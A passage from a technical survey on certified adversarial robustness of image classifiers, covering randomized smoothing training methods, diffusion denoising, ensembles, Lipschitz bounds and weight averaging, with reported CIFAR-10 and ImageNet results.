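- a penalty, for correctly classified images, proportional to the amount by which the certified radius falls short of a target.

They compute the radius from soft scores on 16 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, and multiply the logits by 16 so that the scores resemble votes. The target is necessary because the slope of Φ⁻¹ rises from 2.5 at a score of 0.5 to about 2,500 at 0.9999, so without a target a few very safe images could dominate the weight update. In their experiments the target is 4σ, just above the 3.81σ that CERTIFY can certify from 100,000 samples.

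MACER trains faster than SmoothAdv because it doesn't run an attack. On one P100 graphics card, Zhai and colleagues took 62 hours to train a CIFAR-10 model with MACER at σ = 0.25, compared with 83 hours for SmoothAdv and 1.3 hours for training with noise alone. MACER trained for almost three times as many epochs as SmoothAdv, so each epoch was about four times faster.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that MACER performs better than all earlier methods, based on the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. With σ = 0.5, MACER certified more images than the SmoothAdv model they chose for comparison at radius 0.25 (60% versus 46%), but fewer at radius 1.5 (19% versus 29%). The average radii were close, at 0.726 for MACER and 0.709 for SmoothAdv. With σ = 0.25, they report averages of 0.556 for MACER and 0.538 for SmoothAdv, but a later evaluation of released models reversed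 the order, with 0.531 and 0.544.

### More distant adversarial examples: SmoothMix

That later evaluation comes from Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*. They point out that a smoothed classifier may already be robust beyond the ε that SmoothAdv uses, so a fixed ε can be too restrictive. They also found that smoothed classifiers are overconfident away from the data. For a CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.5, the leading wrong class received an average of 24% of the votes on unperturbed test images, but 82% on images attacked within distance 5. Points in such a confident region have a large radius of their own, which limits how large the radius of the original image can be.

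SmoothMix runs the SmoothAdv attack without the distance limit ε, so only the number and length of the steps limit how far the attacked image can get from the original. It then trains on blends of the two images. The further a blend is from the original, the closer its label is to equal probabilities for all classes. The blends go at most halfway to the attacked image, because the attack can turn the image into a recognisable example of another class, and training the network to give all classes equal probabilities for such an image could harm it. Optionally, SmoothMix also replaces the original image with the result of the attack's first step, which adds some of the effect of SmoothAdv with almost no extra computation.

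Jeong and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and σ = 0.5. Consistency training, in the fourth row, penalises differences between the outputs for noisy copies of the same image:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0.525 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0.684 |
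| MACER | 64.2 | 57.5 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 0.691 |
| Consistency | 64.3 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 0.720 |
| SmoothMix with the extra step | 61.8 | 55.9 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 0.737 |

All four methods are far better than noise alone and differ little from each other. SmoothMix's lead at large radii depends on the ε chosen for SmoothAdv. The 2019 model with σ = 0.5 and ε = 2 certified 38% at radius 1.0 and 28% at radius 1.5, slightly more than SmoothMix, but its ordinary accuracy was about five points lower.

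### Removing the noise before classifying

The smoothing bound holds for any base classifier, including one that consists of a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. If the denoiser removes the noise well, the ordinary classifier doesn't need to be robust to it. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this approach to certify an existing classifier without retraining it. With denoisers trained for the purpose, it certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, well below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues certified.

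Better denoisers changed this. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise and therefore learn to do so at many noise levels. A diffusion model expects an image of the form √α · x plus noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on the time step. Scaling the smoothed classifier's noisy image by √α gives exactly this form if

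σ² = (1 − α)/α.

For example, α is ½ when σ = 1. The method finds the matching time step, scales the noisy image, denoises it in a single pass and classifies the result.

Running a diffusion model in the usual many small steps gave worse results than a single pass. Each step adds fresh noise, and the model fills in details that may belong to another class. Training on many noise levels also helped. At σ = 0.5, a classifier was right on 72% of images cleaned by a standard diffusion model, but only on 60% of those cleaned by a model trained for that noise level alone.

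These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 as Carlini and colleagues compare them, for σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 only, with the best model at each radius:

| Method | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | No | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| MACER | No | 71.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| SmoothMix | No | 67.9 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned classifier | No | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
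| SmoothAdv | Yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned classifier | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Denoising clearly helps at the two smaller radii even without extra data, but SmoothAdv is still ahead at radius 1.0. Leaving out σ = 0.12 puts SmoothAdv at a disadvantage at radius 0.25, where its best model with extra data certified 81% in 2019.

On ImageNet the diffusion approach used a classifier with extra training data, and none of the other methods in the table did:

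| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 56 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 20 |
| MACER | 57 | 43 | 31 | 25 | 14 |
| SmoothMix | 50 | 43 | 38 | 26 | 20 |
| Diffusion | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to radius 2, but DRT, an ensemble method in their comparison, scores higher at radius 1.5 (39.8%) and radius 2 (30.4%). At radius 3, DRT's 23.4% is ten points higher than the diffusion result. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model generates features of the wrong class.

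But the gain at small radii is large. At radius 1, even the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt of 2026 certifies only 22.4% of ImageNet images, though it needs one forward pass per image and has no failure probability. The diffusion approach used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and 100,000 of each CIFAR-10 image. At the reported speed on an A100 processor, each CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes.

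### Work since 2022

Researchers have since improved on these figures, mostly by changing the steps around the denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch, known as covariate shift, between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on. Jang (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images but leaves out those with invented content, which he detects by the classifier's low confidence. He reports the highest certified accuracy of any denoising method at every ℓ2 radius tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

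Other work adapts the procedure to each input. A single σ is a compromise, since images near a decision boundary need little noise and those farther away could tolerate more. But if σ depends on the input, a perturbation can change σ too, and the bound of 1/σ no longer applies directly. Jeong and colleagues argue that the resulting guarantees get worse as the number of pixels grows. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) nevertheless pursues alternatives to one global noise level. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the denoising instead. It treats a guided diffusion model as a long sequence of noisy steps and uses differential privacy to bound how much a perturbation can affect the whole sequence. With one form of guidance, this raised both ordinary accuracy and certified ℓ2 accuracy on ImageNet.

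The radius formula has not changed. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, but it still describes Cohen and Salman's kind of certificate as the best-performing form of smoothing.

The highest recent percentages are for ℓ1 perturbations. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ1 radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best of the 2019 and 2020 methods it lists. These figures are not comparable with the ones above, because an ℓ1 ball is much smaller than the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. The method passes the noise through a local linear approximation of the network and fits a standard distribution to the class probabilities. Its certificates are valid for the real network only if a proven bound covers the error of both approximations, whereas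 CERTIFY needs only the vote counts.

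## Averaging several models

SmoothAdv and its successors train a single network to handle noise better. Another way to enlarge the certified radius is to train several networks, called members, and average their scores to form an ensemble. The ensemble's Lipschitz constant is never larger than the largest of its members' constants, but its margin can be smaller than every member's, and at some inputs it is zero.

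### The Lipschitz constant of an ensemble

Let h₁, …, h_N be the scores that N members give to the same class, and let the weights α₁, …, α_N be nonnegative and add up to 1. The ensemble's score is h = α₁h₁ + … + α_N h_N. If h_j has Lipschitz constant L_j, then for any inputs x and y

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ α₁|h₁(x) − h₁(y)| + … + α_N|h_N(x) − h_N(y)| ≤ (α₁L₁ + … + α_N L_N) · ‖x − y‖.

The ensemble's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the weighted average of its members' constants. The proof works for any norm, and it also applies to the difference between two class scores. The Lipschitz constant of that difference gives larger certified radii than the constants of the separate scores.

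The Lipschitz constant of an averaged model can be lower than the average of its members' constants if the members are steepest in different directions or at different inputs. For example, 3x₁ and 3x₂ each have an ℓ2 constant of 3, but their average, 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, has a constant of about 2.12.

### How the margin can vanish

Suppose two models give the scores (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.75, 0) to three classes. Each has a margin of 0.5. If every score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, each model has a certified radius of 0.25. With equal weights, the ensemble's scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the first two classes tie and the radius is zero.

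Petrov and colleagues prove that such a tie is possible whenever two members predict different classes, however robust those members are. As the weight moves from one member to the other, the ensemble's prediction has to change at some point. The scores change continuously with the weight, so the top two classes tie at that point.

If all members predict the same class A, the ensemble's certified radius is at least as large as the smallest member's. The ensemble's lead over another class i is then the weighted average of the members' leads, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the weighted average of their constants. The ratio of these two averages is at least the smallest of the members' own ratios of lead to constant.

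An averaged model's radius may be smaller than that of its best member. In an example by Petrov and colleagues, two models agree on the top two classes, and each has a single Lipschitz constant for all its scores. The first has a margin of 1 and a constant of 0.5, which gives a radius of 1. The second has a margin of 0.75 and a constant of 0.2, which gives a radius of 1.875. Averaging them with equal weights gives a margin of 0.875, a constant of 0.35 and a radius of 1.25. No choice of weights gives a larger radius than the second model alone.

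### Sets of gradients in place of a constant

As in their one-dimensional example, Petrov and colleagues replace the single constant with the function's possible slopes, now collected in a set S that contains every gradient the function can have. They call a function S-Lipschitz if a perturbation δ never raises its output by more than

the largest value of s · δ over all s in S.

If S is the set of all vectors with dual norm at most L, this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. A smaller S gives a tighter bound in the directions it leaves out, so the certified region of perturbations need not be a ball.

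The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the ensemble's set of gradients contains all sums α₁s₁ + α₂s₂, where s₁ is from the first member's set and s₂ is from the second's.

Suppose there are two classes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and both members have a lead of 1. The first member's lead has slopes of up to 1 along x₁ and up to 0.2 along x₂, and the second member's slopes are the other way round. The first member certifies a distance of 1 along x₁ and 5 along x₂. The ensemble has slopes of up to 0.6 along both, so it certifies 1.67 along each. Its worst direction is the diagonal, where it certifies 1.18, while each member's certified ℓ2 radius is 0.98. Members with different weak directions can therefore compensate for each other even if they agree on the classes.

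### Three possible outcomes

Petrov and colleagues compare the perturbations that an ensemble certifies with those that its members certify, and distinguish three outcomes:

- In a uniform improvement, the ensemble certifies everything that any member certifies, and more.
- In a uniform reduction, it fails to certify some perturbations that all members certify, and certifies nothing beyond what they all do.
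- Otherwise it certifies at least what all members certify, but nothing that no member does.

The outcome depends on how far the members agree:

| The members agree on | Uniform improvement | In between | Uniform reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class and runner-up, with one gradient set per member for all classes | No | Always | No |
| Predicted class | Possible | Possible | No |
| Neither | Possible | Possible | Possible |

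If all members have the same constant for every class, only the margins matter. This is the case when they are smoothed classifiers with the same σ and the radius comes from a single Lipschitz bound. The following pairs of models, each averaged with equal weights, show the possibilities:

| Scores of the first | Scores of the second | Their margins | Ensemble's scores | Its margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
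| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.2 and 0.6 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 0.2 and 0.2 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| (0.51, 0.49, 0) | (0, 0.49, 0.51) | 0.02 and 0.02 | (0.255, 0.49, 0.255) | 0.235 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 |

In the second row, both models predict the same class but have different runners-up, so neither runner-up has a high average score. In the third row, the ensemble predicts a class that neither model predicts, and with a much larger margin than either.

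Petrov and colleagues recommend ensembles whose members predict the same class but differ on the runner-up. They also point out that averaging cannot improve accuracy if all members predict the same class at every input, because the ensemble then predicts that class too.

### A limit on the margin

If each member's scores are nonnegative and add up to 1, an ensemble's margin can't exceed the largest member margin by much. Let r be that largest margin and K the number of classes:

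1. In each member, the top two scores add up to at most 1 and differ by at most r. The top score is therefore at most (1 + r)/2, and so is the ensemble's top score.
2. The other K − 1 classes share at least (1 − r)/2 of the ensemble's total. The highest of them gets at least an equal share, (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).
3. The ensemble's margin is at most the difference, (1 + r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

With ten classes, averaging can raise a margin of 0.2 to at most 0.56, and a margin of 0.9 to at most 0.94. An ensemble of nine members reaches this limit if they all predict the same class but each has a different runner-up. With two classes, averaging cannot raise the margin above that of the best member.

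Petrov and colleagues conclude that ensembling does little for classifiers that are already robust. This holds for a radius proportional to the margin, but Lemma 2, the bound on Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed score, can give a larger gain. For example, nine smoothed members whose top two scores are 0.95 and 0.05, so that r is 0.9, each have a certified radius of 1.64σ. If their runner-up classes all differ, the ensemble's top two scores are 0.95 and 0.0056, and its radius is 2.09σ. The margin grows by 5% and the radius by 27%. However, CERTIFY would not show this gain because it uses only the score of the predicted class.

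### Margins of real ensembles

Petrov and colleagues tested which outcomes occur in practice, using networks that Horváth, Müller and colleagues had released with *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021). Three ensembles each had six 20-layer residual networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. A fourth had three 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet. Petrov and colleagues smoothed each network separately, then averaged the smoothed scores with equal weights. They evaluated on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images.

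| Ensemble | Average margin of one member | Average margin of the ensemble | Images where the ensemble's margin is larger than that member's | Uniform improvement | Uniform reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 35.5% | 0% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 43.7% | 0% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 47.6% | 0% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 43.2% | 1.4% | 10.2% |

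On one CIFAR-10 image, some of the six networks predicted horse and the others predicted deer. Their margins averaged 0.19 and the smallest was 0.09, but the ensemble's margin was 0.007. On one ImageNet image, three networks made three different wrong predictions, each with a margin of at least 0.21, and the ensemble's margin was 0.008.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that anyone who cares about robustness should choose one of the networks over the ensemble, but this does not follow for certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions. Where all members agree, the ensemble's margin is at least the average of theirs, so its average margin over all images can be smaller only because of images on which they disagree. At least one member is wrong on each of those images, and its confident mistakes raise its average margin. As Petrov and colleagues say, a person would probably hesitate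 over both pictures, and the ensemble's small margin may be a sign of better calibration.

### Averaging and noise in either order

For soft outputs, it makes no difference whether one averages the models first or smooths them first. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

E[α₁h₁(x + δ) + … + α_N h_N(x + δ)] = α₁E[h₁(x + δ)] + … + α_N E[h_N(x + δ)].

The averaged output still lies between 0 and 1, so it meets the only condition of Salman and colleagues' two lemmas. Therefore, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ however many models are averaged, and only p_A and p_B can change.

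Averaging the members' scores often gives a smaller radius than the average of their individual radii. Suppose there are two classes and two members with smoothed scores of 0.99 and 0.6 for the same class. Their radii are 2.33σ and 0.25σ, which average 1.29σ, but the ensemble's score of 0.795 gives a radius of 0.82σ. Because Φ⁻¹ curves upward above ½, the ensemble's radius never exceeds the average when there are two classes and the members agree. One could instead average the members' values of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which are all 1-Lipschitz. The ensemble's radius would then equal the average, 1.29σ, but each member would need a separate confidence limit.

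The order does matter for hard votes. Suppose three models are each right on 80% of the noisy copies, and their errors are independent:

- If one smooths each model and then averages the vote shares, p_A is 0.8 and the radius is 0.84σ.
- If the three models take a majority vote on each noisy copy, the vote is right on 0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 89.6% of copies, and the radius is 1.26σ.

In the second procedure, the other models can outvote one model's mistake on a noisy copy before it is counted. With two classes, this raises the margin from 0.6 to 0.79. The limit derived above, which allows no gain, does not apply because a majority vote is not an average. The certificate is still valid because the whole ensemble acts as one base classifier. The gain disappears if the three models always make the same errors. If each model is right on only 40% of copies, voting lowers this to 35%.

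### Less variation across the noisy copies

Horváth and colleagues use the second order. On each noisy copy they average the members' logits, take the class with the highest average as the ensemble's vote, and count the votes with CERTIFY. They explain the benefit by the variance of the lead. For a fixed image, let the lead of class A over another class have mean m and variance v in every member, and let ζ be the correlation between two members' leads. Averaging k members leaves the mean at m. The variance of the average combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k², which gives

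v · (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

As k grows, this variance approaches ζ · v. Suppose that there are two classes and that the lead is Gaussian and varies only because of the noise. Then p_A is Φ(m/√v), so the radius is σ · m/√v. With ζ = 0.5, an ensemble of three members increases the radius by 22%, ten by 35% and fifty by 40%, and the increase cannot exceed 41% for any number of members. If m is negative, a lower variance makes the ensemble wrong on more of the copies.

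For one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image, Horváth and colleagues fitted this kind of model to 50 small networks. It predicted that going from one network to 50 would raise the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many noisy copies of the image for one network would raise it by only 28%. Their variance includes both differences between training runs and the effect of the noise. Those differences are fixed once the networks are trained, so the prediction describes an average over possible ensembles.

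The measured gains are smaller. Horváth and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 110-layer networks and σ = 0.5. The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, and the average certified radius:

| Training | Members | Ordinary accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 22.0 | 10.8 | 0.535 |
| Noise only | 10 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 0.648 |
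| Consistency | 1 | 63.2 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 22.4 | 0.708 |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0 | 49.4 | 38.6 | 26.2 | 0.756 |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 28.0 | 0.707 |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 30.4 | 0.730 |

Averaging ten networks raised the average radius by 21% for noise-only training, 7% for consistency training and 3% for SmoothAdv. An ensemble of ten noise-only networks still does worse than a single SmoothAdv network at radius 1.0, and much worse at 1.5. On ImageNet with σ = 1, averaging three networks raised the average radius by 11%, 8% and 5% for the same three training methods, respectively.

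Most of the gain comes from the first three to five models. Three 20-layer networks trained only with noise did better than one 110-layer network, though together they had only 47% as many parameters. Horváth and colleagues also gave a single network more noisy copies of each input, so that it used as much computation as the ensemble. The extra copies helped only marginally at most radii, and the single network did better than the ensemble only at radii larger than the ensemble could certify.

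Certifying an image with CERTIFY takes about a million forward passes for an ensemble of ten networks. Horváth and colleagues reduce this in two ways. They query the most accurate networks first and skip the rest if the first few agree. They also test one radius chosen in advance, drawing 100 noisy copies, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, and stop as soon as the result is clear. Splitting α over the four stages keeps the guarantee. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, the two methods together made certification 67 times faster, so certifying the ensemble took less time than certifying a single network with CERTIFY. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.5, they made it 12 times faster.

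### Members with different gradients

The networks in these ensembles differ only in their random seeds. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, train the members together so that they differ in a useful way. (This is not the group that compared local constants with accuracy under attack.) Their theorem assumes that the gradient of every score changes by at most β per unit of distance. Let m be the ensemble's lead over another class at x, and G the length of the average of the members' gradients of that lead. At distance r, the lead is then at least

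m − G·r − β·r².

The first two terms describe a straight decline, and the third limits the effect of curvature. The prediction is safe within distance r if G is at most m/r − βr for every other class, and unsafe if G exceeds m/r + βr for some class. A robust ensemble therefore needs a large lead and a short average gradient. The average of two gradients of length 1 has length 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

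Yang and colleagues' theorem requires only that the average gradient be small compared with the margin. They describe diverse gradients and large margins as sufficient and necessary for robustness, but parallel gradients also satisfy the theorem if they are small enough.

An ordinary network may have no useful β, but Yang and colleagues prove that smoothed soft scores have β = 2/σ². Even then, the condition can never certify a radius above 0.71σ, because the lead is at most 1. They therefore use the theorem only to design the training, and they compute the certificates from votes, as Horváth and colleagues do. They call averaging the models first and then smoothing the result "ensemble-before-smoothing".

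Their method, diversity-regularised training (DRT), adds two penalties to the loss. Both apply to every pair of members that classify a noisy training image correctly, and both use each member's lead of the true class over its own runner-up:

- The gradient penalty is the length of the sum of the two leads' gradients.
- The margin penalty is minus the sum of the two leads.

Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of three, with the same network types as in the SmoothAdv experiments. The table gives the highest certified accuracy, in percent, over σ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1:

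| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, one network | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Noise only, plain ensemble | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Noise only, DRT ensemble | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| SmoothAdv, one network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SmoothAdv, plain ensemble | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
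| SmoothAdv, DRT ensemble | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

Yang and colleagues call the gains from plain ensembling negligible, usually below 2%. That fits their ImageNet results, but on CIFAR-10 the gain for noise-only networks is about six percentage points at radii 0.5 and 1.0. DRT adds more, especially at large radii. DRT on noise-only networks roughly matched SmoothAdv at radius 1.0 and did slightly better at 2.0, in about half the training time.

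The SmoothAdv baseline is weak, however. The DRT ensemble beats the best single SmoothAdv models of 2019 by only one to two points at the four radii in the table, though those models were the best of hundreds.

On ImageNet, DRT lowers ordinary accuracy. With SmoothAdv training, ordinary accuracy was 54.6% for one network, 55.2% for a plain ensemble and 49.8% for a DRT ensemble. Certified accuracy at radius 3 was 20.4%, 22.0% and 23.2%, respectively. The gradient penalty falls when the gradients point in opposite directions, but also when they get shorter, as under an ordinary smoothness penalty. The comparison therefore does not show how much of DRT's gain comes from diversity.

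### Why the gains and the pessimism are compatible

Horváth and colleagues found that averaging networks increased robustness, while Petrov and colleagues found that averaging some of the same networks reduced it. The results differ partly because of the order of averaging and smoothing. Petrov and colleagues smoothed each network before averaging, so every mistake a network made on a noisy copy counted toward the average. Averaging the three models in the voting example this way would not have made them more robust.

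They also used a different measure and a stricter comparison. Their average margin includes wrong predictions, so a single network scores higher for being confident even when it is wrong. A uniform improvement requires the ensemble to beat the best member on each image, but nobody knows in advance which member that will be. An ensemble that ranks second on every image could still certify more images than any single network.

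The two groups agree on the size of the gain. Petrov and colleagues predict that ensembling helps least when the members are already robust, and the measured gains in average radius fall from 21% for noise-only training to 3% for SmoothAdv. The theory doesn't cover hard votes, but they have a similar limit, because a network that is right on almost every noisy copy leaves few mistakes for the others to correct.

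### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

An ensemble can also combine models with different strengths. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) mixes an accurate model that has no useful Lipschitz bound with a robust but less accurate one. The weighted average of their Lipschitz constants gives no useful bound, because one of the constants may be infinite. The mixture's robustness can still be certified because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much the accurate model can change the mixture's output.

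Let α be the weight on the robust model, y its predicted class, and L_y and L_i the Lipschitz constants of its probabilities for y and another class i. Let m be its lead of y over i at x. For a perturbation δ:

1. At worst, the accurate model gives class i a probability of 1 and class y a probability of 0. This takes 1 − α off the mixture's lead.
2. The robust model's lead is still at least m − (L_y + L_i) · ‖δ‖, and it enters the mixture with weight α.
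3. The mixture's lead is therefore at least α · (m − (L_y + L_i) · ‖δ‖) − (1 − α).

Solving for the distance at which this reaches zero gives the certified radius, the smallest value over all other classes i of

(m − (1 − α)/α) / (L_y + L_i).

This is the usual formula with a fixed amount, (1 − α)/α, subtracted from the robust model's lead, m. The radius is positive only if α is greater than 1/(1 + m), so with a lead of 0.6 the robust model needs more than 62.5% of the weight. Since m is at most 1, the robust model always needs more than half. Averaging logits would not work, because the accurate model's logits are unbounded.

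The mixture's certificate is never larger than the robust model's own. Mixing improves ordinary accuracy, and the improvement depends on the robust model being less confident when it is wrong. With α = 0.8, the deduction is 0.25, so the accurate model can change the robust model's prediction only where the robust model's lead is below 0.25. Bai and colleagues find that robust models' mistakes tend to have small leads.

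If the robust model is a smoothed classifier, Lemma 2 gives a better radius. Bai and colleagues scale its scores to include the worst case of the accurate model, then apply the lemma to the scaled scores, which gives

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(α · p_A) − Φ⁻¹(α · p_B + 1 − α)).

Scaling wastes some of the bound, because the lemma then allows for scores that the scaled model cannot reach. Applying Lemma 2 to the original scores is never worse. A perturbation of length t · σ leaves the robust model with a lead of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + t), and the certificate holds as long as this exceeds (1 − α)/α. The table compares the radii for σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1:

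| Weight α on the robust model | Deduction | Constant from Lemma 1, as stated | Lemma 2, scaled scores | Lemma 2, original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

To test the certificates on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues combined smoothed classifiers with an ordinary network that had 98.5% accuracy. They increased σ for the smoothed classifiers and used the ordinary network to recover the lost accuracy. At the same accuracy on clean images, the mixture certified considerably larger radii than a smoothed classifier alone. These radii are estimates because they come from plain averages over 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

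In their best-known experiment, a further network sets α separately for each input, giving the robust model more weight when an attack seems likely. On CIFAR-100, this mixture had 85.2% ordinary accuracy and 38.7% accuracy under a strong set of attacks with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. An attacker can also try to lower α, so the radius above applies only if α has a guaranteed minimum and the formula uses that minimum in place of α.

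### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of k networks takes k times as long to run as one. Averaging the networks' weights avoids this by producing a single network, but the Lipschitz bound for averaged scores does not apply to the network with averaged weights.

The network w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x) computes ReLU(x) with weights (w₁, w₂) of either (10, 0.1) or (0.1, 10). Both versions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does the average of their outputs. Averaging their weights instead gives (5.05, 5.05), and the resulting network has a Lipschitz constant of 5.05², or about 25.5. With 100 and 0.01 in place of 10 and 0.1, the constant would be about 2,500, so the members' Lipschitz constants alone cannot bound that of the weight-averaged network.

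Averaging weights can also erase what the networks have learned. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x with two neurons, which have first-layer weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order computes the same function, but every weight in the average of the two networks is zero.

Averaging the weights preserves limits on each layer's spectral norm, because the spectral norm of an average of matrices is at most the average of their spectral norms. If every network's first layer has a norm of at most c₁, its second at most c₂ and so on, then the averaged layers satisfy the same limits, and c₁ · c₂ · … is a Lipschitz bound for the averaged network. In the example, the smallest limits that hold for every network are 10 and 10, so the guaranteed bound is 100. If all layers have a spectral norm of at most 1 and the activations are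 1-Lipschitz, the bound is still 1 after averaging.

However, the bound may become much looser because an average of orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. Averaging a rotation by 45 degrees with one by −45 degrees gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. Ten such layers shrink it to 3%, and the margins shrink accordingly. If training uses a map from free parameters to valid weights, such as the Cayley transform, one can average the free parameters instead. The Cayley transform then returns an orthogonal matrix, although the new network may compute a function quite different from those of the averaged networks.

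For ordinary ReLU networks, rescaling before averaging prevents the problem in the first example. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next by the same number leaves the function unchanged, as long as the biases are rescaled to match. Rescaling can therefore give every layer of a network the same spectral norm. If the network has D layers and a product bound of P, each layer has norm P^(1/D). After averaging, each layer's norm is at most the average of the members' layer norms, so the new network's product bound is at most the average of the members' product bounds. In the example, rescaling turns both sets of weights into (1, 1), and the averaged network has a slope of 1. Rescaling does not help when the networks' neurons are in different orders.

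Averaging weights increases the slope much less when the networks' weights are close together. For example, networks with weights of (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1) each have a slope of about 1, and the averaged network has a slope of 1.009.

Gaussian smoothing works for a weight-averaged network as for any other. The Lipschitz bound on Φ⁻¹ of its smoothed scores is 1/σ, even if averaging made the network itself much steeper. Certifying it takes one forward pass per noisy copy of the input, instead of the k passes needed for an ensemble of k networks. The certified radius depends on whether the averaged network still classifies noisy images correctly.
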